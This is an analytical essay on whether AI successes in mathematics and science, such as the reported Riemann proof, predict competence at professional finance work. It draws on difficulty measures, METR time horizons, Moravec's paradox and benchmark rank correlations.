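# Does AI success on hard scientific tasks predict competence at easier professional work such as finance?

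## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

People often reason about artificial intelligence (AI) using the inference from hard to easy, which is the step from "the system succeeds at a harder task" to "it will succeed at an easier task of another kind". Forecasters, executives and columnists make this inference when they base expectations about office work on news about science. They reason that if a model can prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, it can surely do the job of a financial analyst, because many people do that job competently and almost nobody proves such theorems.

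Finance is a useful field for testing the inference because most of the work happens on a computer, employers pay well for it, and researchers have built tests that resemble it. By late 2026, models had helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics, but the best of them still missed about a third or more of what the leading finance tests require. The gap may mean that the inference is unsound, that competence in finance follows success in science after a delay, or that people count success differently in the two fields.

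### Who makes the inference

The bluntest version of the claim is the headline of Munchau (2026), *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*. Munchau wrote the article ten days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Munchau worries less about mathematicians than about everyone else. He recalls that Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet".

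Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, gave the argument more structure in a post on X on 22 November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports the post, including Wang's remark that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" beside the Riemann hypothesis. Wang starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for teenagers. He holds that the hardest problems in that contest take more sheer intellect than the daily work of engineers and business people; Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, and Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* both paraphrase this comparison. Models of that time could not do most of that daily work. Wang attributes this to their need for domain knowledge, context and know-how, and says that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck",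 as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Developers then spent two years closing those other gaps, and the models became strong at coding and cybersecurity. After the Riemann proof, Wang thinks, the barriers between AI and the best humans in every field are "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing ...".

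This claim is weaker than Munchau's headline. Wang says the models are intelligent enough for business work but leaves open how long the rest will take. The rest, such as knowing which adjustments to earnings a lender will accept or getting access to the client's accounting system, could be most of a banker's job. Wang also has a stake in the answer, since Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure. That is a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't rebut his argument.

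People in finance had a version of the idea well before the recent results. In a piece for the bank UBS (2020), the economist and Nobel laureate Robert Merton reported that people in financial technology thought it was only a matter of time before software became "better than the average analyst" and then "better than the best analysts".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, drew a narrower conclusion from the Riemann proof. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a comment in which he expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This version of the claim does not involve difficulty. On Yudkowsky's view, whether AI becomes very good at finance next depends on how much of finance anyone can definitely test.

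### The argument in four premises

None of these people sets the inference out step by step, so its full form is a reconstruction. It needs four premises:

1. A single scale of difficulty covers tasks from different fields, and it holds for AI systems.
2. Professional finance lies lower on that scale than scientific discovery.
3. A system that succeeds at one level succeeds at everything below it.
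4. Researchers have measured success in the same way on both sides.

These premises imply that a system able to make scientific discoveries will succeed at professional finance. The argument is valid. Let *d* be the difficulty of a task and *a* the ability of a system, and suppose the system succeeds exactly when *d* ≤ *a*. A discovery shows that *d*(discovery) ≤ *a*. If *d*(finance) < *d*(discovery), then *d*(finance) < *a*, so the system succeeds at finance. Any dispute must be about whether a single number can describe a task's difficulty, whether that number is lower for finance, whether success has a sharp threshold, and whether "success" means the same thing in both fields.

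The first premise is appealing because it fits our experience with people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, observed in 2024 that a person's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. That is why an employer can reasonably hire a mathematics graduate to value bonds. According to The Indian Express, Karpathy's point was that AI lacks this regularity, and he coined the term "jagged intelligence" for a profile in which some things work extremely well and others fail badly, with no obvious sign of which is which. For example, a few months after systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they told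 him to walk. One trick question put to an older generation of models proves little by itself, but it illustrates how the first premise could fail, because a task that is among the easiest for people may not be among the easiest for AI.

Fields may also have an order of difficulty for AI that differs from the human one. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes an order from deductive to inductive fields. AI succeeds first in pure mathematics, then in theoretical computer science, and later in physics, because only experiments can decide between rival physical theories. The proposal is an impression from a few weeks of news. If it is roughly right, a forecast for finance would depend on how much of the work is deduction from given facts, and very little on how many people can do the job.

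On the second premise, Wang measures difficulty by the intellect a task requires, and by that measure he is plainly right about most finance work. Forecasting a supermarket's sales doesn't take the insight of a great number theorist. But finance can be hard in another way. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026), a blog article by finance practitioners and academics, argues that investment analysis and risk management lack "stable ground truths" because what counts as a good decision shifts with market conditions, involves probabilities, and depends heavily on rare disasters. Unlike a mathematical proof, which stays valid, a sound way of picking bank shares in 2006 might have ruined its user by 2009.

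The third premise is that ability lies on a single scale, so a system that can do a hard task can also do any easier one. Real work fits this less neatly because a job is a bundle of tasks, and a system may do most of them well but fail at one. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told The Indian Express that in a job with many tasks, "some tasks will be automated and some will not". The newspaper draws a comparison with the pocket calculator, which by the 1960s could add and multiply much faster than a person but replaced no accountants. Defenders of the inference can fairly answer that a calculator does one thing, whereas a language model attempts the whole bundle. The comparison still shows how a machine can be superhuman at one part of a job without eliminating the job.

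The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A discovery is a single success, and the public usually hears nothing about the failures around it. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the author suspects that when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős in 2026, the company had first searched across all the open Erdős problems until it got a hit. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* cites a related complaint from the computer scientist Cal Newport, that the company picks convenient targets, like a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight. That charge is much harder to bring against the Riemann proof because, as thezvi notes, people had for decades named that problem in advance as the one to watch. Even so, the proof is one success, whereas a finance test averages a model's successes and failures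 over every task in a list that somebody else chose.

The argument is valid, so if a system has made discoveries and still falls short in finance, at least one premise is false. The record as of late 2026 suggests that such a system exists, but Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, while most published finance scores come from models available to customers. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how that version would do on a bank's spreadsheets. This uncertainty is slightly smaller for the Erdős result, which a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce, according to The Intrinsic Perspective.

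### Four meanings of "predicts"

The claim that AI success in science predicts competence in finance can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

The claim may be about containment, meaning that the hard task includes the easy one, so anyone who has done the hard task has already done the easy one. One can test this without statistics by breaking both tasks into their parts and comparing them.

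A looser, statistical claim is that, across many models, those with higher science scores also tend to have higher finance scores. This can be true, and useful for forecasting, even if the tasks have nothing in common. Among children, for example, shoe size predicts reading scores because both increase with age. Similarly, a newer model may beat an older one at both proofs and spreadsheets just because its developers spent more on everything.

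The causal claim differs from the statistical one. Children with larger shoes tend to read better because they are older, but buying a child larger shoes won't improve their reading. The causal claim here is that training a model on mathematics or science makes it better at finance. Researchers call this effect transfer, and only an experiment can establish it, for example by training a model on proofs alone and then testing whether its finance scores change.

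Finally, "predicts" may mean that AI will take over the easy task before the hard one. Most people probably assumed this. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* expresses the surprise: "We thought artificial intelligence (AI) would take away mundane jobs first". If the easy task always comes first, AI should replace financial analysts before it proves the Riemann hypothesis. Wang describes the opposite order, in which models mastered the competition problems in 2024 and became good at the supposedly easier engineering work over the next two years, as developers supplied what was missing. A forecaster can still use that pattern to predict that finance will follow mathematics within some years, but needs other evidence to estimate how many.

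The phrase "can do your job" in Munchau's headline is about the present and seems to mean containment, or at least the high-jump bar. Wang means arrival and adds a causal explanation. Containment is the only one of the four meanings under which examining the tasks themselves can settle the claim.

### Does the hard task contain the easy one?

A sprinter who runs 100 metres in 10 seconds can also run it in 12. This inference is safe and needs no theory of athletic talent, because the task is the same and only the standard is lower. It doesn't follow that the same sprinter can swim 100 metres in two minutes, although many amateurs and plenty of sprinters could. The 10-second run is some evidence of strength and fitness, but it doesn't show whether the runner ever learned to swim.

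Merton's two steps, from the average analyst to the best, are two levels of performance on the same task. A program that beat the best analysts at valuing companies would therefore beat the average ones too. The same inference doesn't automatically hold between proving the Riemann hypothesis and doing an analyst's work, because those are different tasks.

AlphaFold shows that an AI system can succeed at a hard scientific task and have no competence at easier professional work. Google DeepMind built it to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. In 2020 its second version came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods on many of the proteins in a blind contest, and in 2024 two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People find this problem much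 harder than reading a balance sheet. Yet AlphaFold cannot answer questions about a balance sheet, because it can only predict the structure of molecules. It takes in a sequence and outputs the positions of atoms, with an estimate of how accurate those positions are.

An earlier AI program, the Logic Theorist, could prove theorems, which few people can do, but could not have sorted a pile of invoices. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built it in 1956, and it proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's three-volume attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes this as stepping carefully through known logic.

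Someone who believes in the inference can fairly object that people base it on general models, which read English, write code and will attempt an analyst's assignment, and not on specialized systems like AlphaFold. The Intrinsic Perspective lists this among the differences between the Erdős result and AlphaFold's protein structures, since OpenAI says its model was not built for that problem. But on this argument, success in finance is plausible mainly because the model is general, and the difficulty of the theorem is secondary. A forecaster learns more about how general a model is by trying it on twenty unlike tasks than from one very hard result in one field.

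Even with a general model, there is still the question of which parts of the job a hard scientific task also involves. Eidosmedia's *Can AI replace investment analysts* lists an analyst's tasks as finding relevant data in a variety of sources, analysing it, modelling how a company would do under hypothetical conditions, recommending investments and presenting the results. (Eidosmedia is a software vendor, but the list is fairly conventional.) Like a long proof, this work requires chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, consistent use of definitions, and nowadays a good deal of code. Other parts of the job have no counterpart in a proof, such as finding out why two filings give different figures for the same year, or putting the downside case on the first page because the client wants it there. Containment therefore holds for some parts of the job but not for the job as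 a whole.

Success on one finance task may not even predict success on another. Fairhurst and Greene (2024), in *How Much Does ChatGPT Know about Finance?*, analysed more than 10,000 language model responses to finance questions and found that accuracy varied with the model, how the question was asked and the kind of task. They concluded that the appropriate use of these models is "task-specific, not job-specific". The accuracy figures are dated because the models tested are now old, but the advice to ask about tasks before jobs is less so.

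### Four kinds of finance work

"Finance" covers work of such different sorts that one verdict on it would be close to meaningless. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

The most familiar kind of finance work is answering questions from documents, such as how much of a company's debt falls due next year, or whether its margin improved once the sale of a warehouse is excluded. The answer is in the filings or follows from them by simple arithmetic, and a second reader can confirm it. This work takes up a large share of an analyst's time. SwissCognitive's *Does investment research make sense in the age of AI* (2025) says that most analyst reports are interpretations of financial statements and news, and that language models already simplify or replace this work. Exam questions are similar because they usually supply the facts, and CFA Institute reports that AI can now pass all three levels of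 its professional exam for investment analysts.

In finance, a model is a spreadsheet that projects a company's sales, costs and debts and calculates what the company is worth. Deal materials are the slides and memoranda bankers use to propose a merger or a sale of shares. Building either means producing documents whose hundreds of small parts must agree with each other. For example, if the number of shares on a model's second sheet is wrong, the price per share on the ninth sheet will also be wrong, as will the slide that quotes it.

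The third kind is judging what matters. An analyst reading a parts manufacturer's contract list notices, without being asked to look for it, that one customer buys 40 per cent of the output and may leave in March. Deciding whether this outweighs three pages of healthy ratios takes judgment, and two experienced people may reasonably disagree. CFA Institute's warning that output can look coherent and authoritative but be wrong applies most strongly here, because the mistake can't be found by checking the output against a line in a document.

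Trading, the fourth kind, is buying and selling for profit. Unlike the work described above, its outcome depends on what other people have already worked out. SwissCognitive cites the market strategist Byron Wien, who defined the best research as a recommendation that went against the consensus and turned out to be right. A correct opinion that everybody shares is already reflected in the price and earns nothing extra. So a model might answer every question about a company's accounts correctly and still have no advantage as a trader.

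### How testers keep score

Most of the evidence about AI in finance comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A finance benchmark could contain 200 questions about annual reports, each with one correct figure, or 50 assignments such as "value this supermarket chain from its last three years of accounts".

Questions with one correct figure are easy to mark, but for the valuation testers need a rubric, which is a list of criteria that experts write for grading the work. The criteria may include using the latest share count, subtracting lease obligations and making the balance sheet balance in every projected year. The rubric score is the share of criteria that the work meets. The pass rate is the share of whole tasks that a system completes to a stated standard, and it can be far lower. Suppose that a rubric has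 20 criteria, that a system meets each one 95 per cent of the time, and that its errors are independent. Its average rubric score is 95 per cent, but if a pass requires all 20 criteria, its chance of passing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In practice, errors tend to occur together in the same pieces of work, which makes the pass rate somewhat higher for the same rubric score. The gap is still large, and it matters to the fourth premise because a bank using the system in this example would have to redo nearly two valuations in three, despite the average rubric score of 95 per cent.

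Valuing a supermarket chain takes many steps, so testers usually give the job to an agent, an AI model that works in stages with tools such as search, code and spreadsheets. The agent looks up the accounts, copies the figures into a workbook, writes the formulas and goes back if it finds a wrong total. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. If the harness has no spreadsheet tool, the same model has to do the whole valuation in running text, where an error in year two carries into every later year. A finance score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and two published scores for one model can differ and both be correct.

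A verifier is anything that can check an answer reliably. Mathematics has an exceptionally good one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge's proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether every step follows from the axioms. A day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the result. The closest equivalent in finance is a formula that tests whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It catches a broken spreadsheet, but it also passes a valuation based on an absurd sales forecast, as long as the sums agree. For questions about documents, the filing itself can serve as a verifier. An analyst who judges that a customer may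 leave in March has no verifier at the time. A trader finds out only later whether a trade made money, and the result owes a good deal to luck.

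## What makes one task harder than another

The first premise requires a single scale of difficulty that covers tasks from different fields and holds for AI systems. Researchers use human-based measures, which record how well people do on a task, model-based measures, which estimate its difficulty from which AI models pass it, and demand-based measures, for which experts or models score the task on the abilities it requires. If the premise were true, all three would rank tasks in about the same order, even across fields.

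This section uses four tasks as examples. A mathematician tries to prove a research-level theorem, a new result good enough for a journal. A graduate student tries to reproduce a published study, using its data to arrive at the numbers in the paper. A junior banker has to build a buyout model, a spreadsheet that works out what an investor would earn by buying a company mostly with borrowed money. An investor tries to beat the index by choosing shares that return more than the market as a whole.

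### Difficulty for people

The simplest human-based measure of difficulty is the share of people who succeed at a task. Hardly anyone could prove a new theorem. More people could reproduce a study, since that takes some graduate training in statistics, and still more could build a buyout model after a course and some practice. Beating a stock index looks easiest by this measure, because many amateurs do it by luck in any one year.

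That order depends on who attempts the task and what counts as success. Nearly everyone with a doctorate in mathematics has proved something new, but most professional fund managers fall behind the index over twenty years, partly because they are competing with each other. So among professionals, choosing shares is the hardest of the four tasks rather than the easiest.

Ranking tasks by the training and working time they require gives the same order as ranking them by the share of the public who succeed. Proving a theorem usually takes a doctorate and then months or years of work. Reproducing a study takes some graduate training and then days or weeks. Building a buyout model takes a degree, a few months on the job and then hours or days. Anyone can buy shares in minutes without training.

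None of these measures records why people find a task hard, and the reason may not apply to a machine. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head with drawing a box around every cat in a photograph. People find the multiplication much harder. Computers could do it in the 1950s, but software didn't match people at marking out objects in pictures until the 2010s.

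### Difficulty estimated from models' results

Model-based measures avoid this problem by ignoring people. The usual method is item response theory, which estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of test items together, from the record of who passed what. A common version uses this formula:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The task's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The exponential function is written as exp.

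Suppose a system has an ability of 2. The theorem has a difficulty of 3, the buyout model has a difficulty of 1, and both tasks have a discrimination of 1.5. The system's chance of proving the theorem is 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18 per cent. Its chance of completing the buyout model is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent. We would expect this pattern if success on hard tasks predicts success on easier ones.

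If the buyout model instead has a discrimination of only 0.3, the system's chance of completing it drops to 57 per cent. Discrimination could be that low if success depended a good deal on things other than ability, such as whether the harness opens the client's files properly. A stronger system, with an ability of 4, would have an 82 per cent chance of proving the theorem but only a 71 per cent chance of completing the buyout model, even though the buyout model is less difficult. So a single scale of ability and difficulty isn't enough to guarantee the inference. The sharp threshold in the four-premise argument is the special case in which discrimination (*a*) is extremely large for every task.

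Choosing shares may not have a usable difficulty. If strong and weak models beat the index about equally often, the task's discrimination is close to zero, and no value of the difficulty *b* fits the results better than any other.

The formula also assumes one ability θ for every task, so fitting it to data from science and finance does not by itself show that one ability covers both. Its estimates depend on which models were tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this matters more for AI than for people, because human populations change slowly, while a new batch of models can alter the results within months. Most versions of the method also cannot estimate a task's difficulty until some models have attempted it, which is a serious drawback for forecasting. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which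 combines many benchmarks into one number, uses similar statistics.

Nobody appears to have run the same set of AI models on all four tasks, so any ranking of how hard the tasks are for AI is partly a guess. The theorem would probably still be the hardest, because most models fail completely at research mathematics. The buyout model might well be harder than the study, although people found the study harder. An agent reproducing a study can check its output against the numbers in the paper, but a buyout model has hundreds of linked cells and no published answer.

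### Difficulty as a profile of demands

Demand-based measures describe a task by what it requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spotting relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, including knowledge of mathematics and of applied fields such as medicine and business. The remaining two measure how unusual the task is and how long it takes a competent person.

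OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, with an average correlation of 0.86. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and gave each model an ability on each of the 18 scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time when the question's other demands are no higher.

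Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales, on which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, yet the researchers predict that the system will fail, because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the system has a 2. On this view, success at one task guarantees success at another only if the first task demands at least as much on *every* scale. Proving a theorem demands far more logical reasoning than building a buyout model, but it demands no knowledge of how lenders rank their claims on a company, so success at either task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

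Zhou and colleagues used the demand scores to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. A benchmark average also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The demand-based predictor scored 0.84 on questions from tasks it was trained on, 0.81 on tasks held out of its training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks held out of its training. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

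These results, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, are fairly encouraging for forecasting across fields, because they show that a description of a task can help predict success before any model tries it. But forecasting from mathematics to banking is similar to predicting results on the held-back benchmarks, where the predictions were weakest, and it may be harder still. The questions were text only, and few required much understanding of other people or an agent acting over many steps. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025.

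Another worry is that a model may score the tasks badly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard students find exam questions diverge from the students' actual results, and that larger models tend to agree with each other more than with the students. This is a reason to check the scores by hand before using them on something like a buyout model. It doesn't refute the demand scales, because judging whether a question needs algebra is easier than judging how many students will fail it.

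The table below ranks the four tasks by each kind of measure. The rankings are rough judgements, and specialists might well disagree about the order of adjacent tasks.

| Measure | Order from hardest to easiest |
|---|---|
| Share of the public who succeed | Theorem, study, buyout model, shares (over one year) |
| Share of professionals who succeed | Shares (over twenty years), theorem, study, buyout model |
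| Years of training | Theorem, study, buyout model, shares |
| Working time | Theorem, study, buyout model, shares |
| Results of current AI models | Theorem, buyout model, study (shares have no stable place) |
| Demand for logical reasoning | Theorem, study, buyout model, shares |
| Demand for business knowledge | Buyout model, shares, study, theorem |
| Demand for understanding other people's beliefs | Shares, buyout model, study, theorem |

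The theorem requires the least business knowledge and the least understanding of what other people believe, and a lot of finance work depends on both. It is the most demanding task in most rows, which is why it seems natural to infer competence at finance from success on the theorem.

### Human time as a scale for machines

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has made the best-known attempt to measure task difficulty for humans and AI on one scale. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a professional an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

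METR gives software tasks to people and to AI agents, and times the people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the data as 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, but for 29 per cent of the tasks it lacked usable timings and relied on an expert's value. It then fits this curve for each model:

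log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty *b*. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which the right side equals zero. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

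The method works only if the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. METR assumed a straight-line relationship between the two. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing the line to curve. They found it close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. So even among software tasks, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

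Differences between fields are much larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer through its screen or web pages. Horizons on most of the benchmarks were growing at similar speeds. They doubled every two to six months for science, mathematics and software, but the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double.

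The absolute numbers are now out of date. By January 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range of under 2 hours to over 20. In the same note, METR (2026) still held that horizons differ between domains "by orders of magnitude".

The gap between reasoning and computer use may matter for building a buyout model. The paper on one computer-use benchmark attributed 75 per cent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent could therefore understand debt repayment and still fail because it clicked on the wrong cell. Developers can avoid this problem by letting the agent write the workbook in code. However, none of the nine benchmarks tested finance, and METR considers each individual result noisy.

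*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much broader comparison, casts doubt on human time as a general scale of difficulty. It tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in each job judged whether a manager would accept the work without edits. On average, models met that standard 60 per cent of the time, and a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. With METR's average slope, the same increase would lower a model's success rate from 60 per cent to about 17 per cent.

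Part of that difference must come from the scoring. A person judging whether a memo is good enough applies a looser standard than a program that tests code, and may pass long pieces of work without noticing their errors. But Mertens and colleagues found sharp differences between job families under a single scoring method. In about half of the families, longer tasks were harder for the models, and in the other half the researchers could not distinguish the effect of length from zero. Knowing that a banker spends ten hours on a buyout model may therefore be of very little help in predicting whether an AI can build one.

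How long a task takes also depends on how much context the person doing it has. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon corresponds to the work of someone with little context, such as a new hire or an outside contractor. A banker who has worked with a client for three years could finish in an afternoon what would take a contractor a week, because she already knows which of the client's figures to trust.

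### Moravec's paradox

The idea that AI reverses the human order of difficulty goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, so people do both superbly without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it feels hard because we are not yet good at it.

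Erdil uses this to forecast which skills AI will master first. People tend to judge a task hard when the best performers are far better than the median person. This gap is small for skills that evolved over a long time, because nearly everyone is good at them. A wide gap suggests that evolution has done little to improve the skill, and Erdil expects AI to master such skills earlier. In December 2024 he predicted that abstract reasoning in mathematics and science would be among the skills AI would master early, along with software engineering and writing novels. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that forecast well.

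The rule gives only weak guidance about finance. A great mathematician is vastly better than a typical one, whereas the best builder of buyout models is probably not ten times better than a competent colleague. That difference suggests AI should be able to prove the theorem before it can build the buyout model. But evolution didn't prepare people for spreadsheets either, which suggests that spreadsheet work should also be relatively easy for AI. Erdil also makes an exception for work where good training data are scarce. Moravec originally contrasted reasoning with perception and movement, and all four tasks involve reasoning, so forecasters stretch the paradox when they use it to explain why bankers are safe from AI.

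The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested the claim and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Thousands of tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and machines, and researchers don't write papers about them. Others, including his example of predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Ignoring both groups leaves only tasks that seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI.

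His objection defeats the strong version of the paradox, that the two orders are opposites, but not the weaker claim that they sometimes differ a lot. A few clear cases are enough to support the weaker claim. One is reading an analogue clock, which children learn to do at primary school. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, the best model read 50.1 per cent of clock faces correctly and people read 90.1 per cent. The model's score may have risen since, as such scores usually do once developers pay attention to them, but it coincided with expert-level results in mathematics. This is the kind of jagged profile that Karpathy described. Such a profile can be stable and still mislead anyone who judges it by human standards.

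### Agreement within a field

Defenders of a common scale of difficulty could argue more narrowly that, within mathematics, the problems people find harder are also harder for AI. The same might be true within finance, even if proving a theorem can't be compared with building a spreadsheet.

Quite a lot of evidence suggests that tasks people find harder are also harder for language models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied whether models make more errors on items that people perceive as difficult, which they called difficulty concordance. They tested 32 models on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and reformatting information. For each set, they used a proxy for human difficulty, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum or letters in an anagram. Accuracy fell as human difficulty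 rose in all five sets, with high correlations for nearly every model.

Yet the same researchers found that the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Difficulty for humans predicted the models' average performance well, but success on hard items did not guarantee success on easy ones, even within addition.

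Those models are several generations old, and the study left out systems that use tools or reason at length. A calculator tool alone would remove the errors in addition. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar lapses in four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, but these were anecdotes, and those models are also out of date. The finding is good evidence that a model's performance can be jagged within a field, but it is weak evidence about how jagged the models of late 2026 are.

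Later work has found that the strength of the agreement varies. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used spelling puzzles from the *New York Times*, with results from 10,000 human solvers for each puzzle. Models tended to miss the same words as people, but the rank correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means identical order. The commercial models were at the top of that range. Among four models from one family, size made almost no difference.

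*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined how well language models mark pupils' short answers, and found that the questions on which human markers disagree are not necessarily the ones that models mark badly. Human markers disagree when a rubric is vague, whereas the models had trouble with children's spelling, among other things. An analyst's work has both kinds of difficulty. Senior bankers may disagree about a growth forecast that a model readily fills in, and the model may then misread a footnote that the bankers would find clear.

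METR's comparison of domains suggests when tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI models. On programming problems, the time people needed strongly predicted whether models succeeded. On questions about videos, the length of the video hardly mattered, and on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price the client paid did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job. METR suspects that length matters when a longer task has more steps that must all go right, and that a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

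A buyout model has many steps that must all go right. If METR's suspicion is correct, an AI that reliably completes a full buyout model should also manage a simple debt schedule, which is one of its parts and uses the same tools. This is a reasonable inference from a hard task to an easier one within finance. It doesn't extend to an AI that proves theorems, because although a proof also has many steps that must all go right, none of them involves building a debt schedule.

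## Whether scores in science and in professional work rise together

The third premise is that a system able to do a hard task can do every easier one. Even if this is not always true, it may hold as a tendency across many models. A large table of benchmark scores makes it possible to test this weaker claim, at least for the fields in the table. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps such a table and has published several analyses of it.

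### How far benchmarks agree on the order of models

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. It used the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to its analysis notes), the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch's notes swap these last two figures, apparently by mistake, since its summary describes the agreement as slightly lower across categories.

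Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. But Epoch's four categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for finance, so the 0.68 mostly reflects how scores on different kinds of technical work rise together. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

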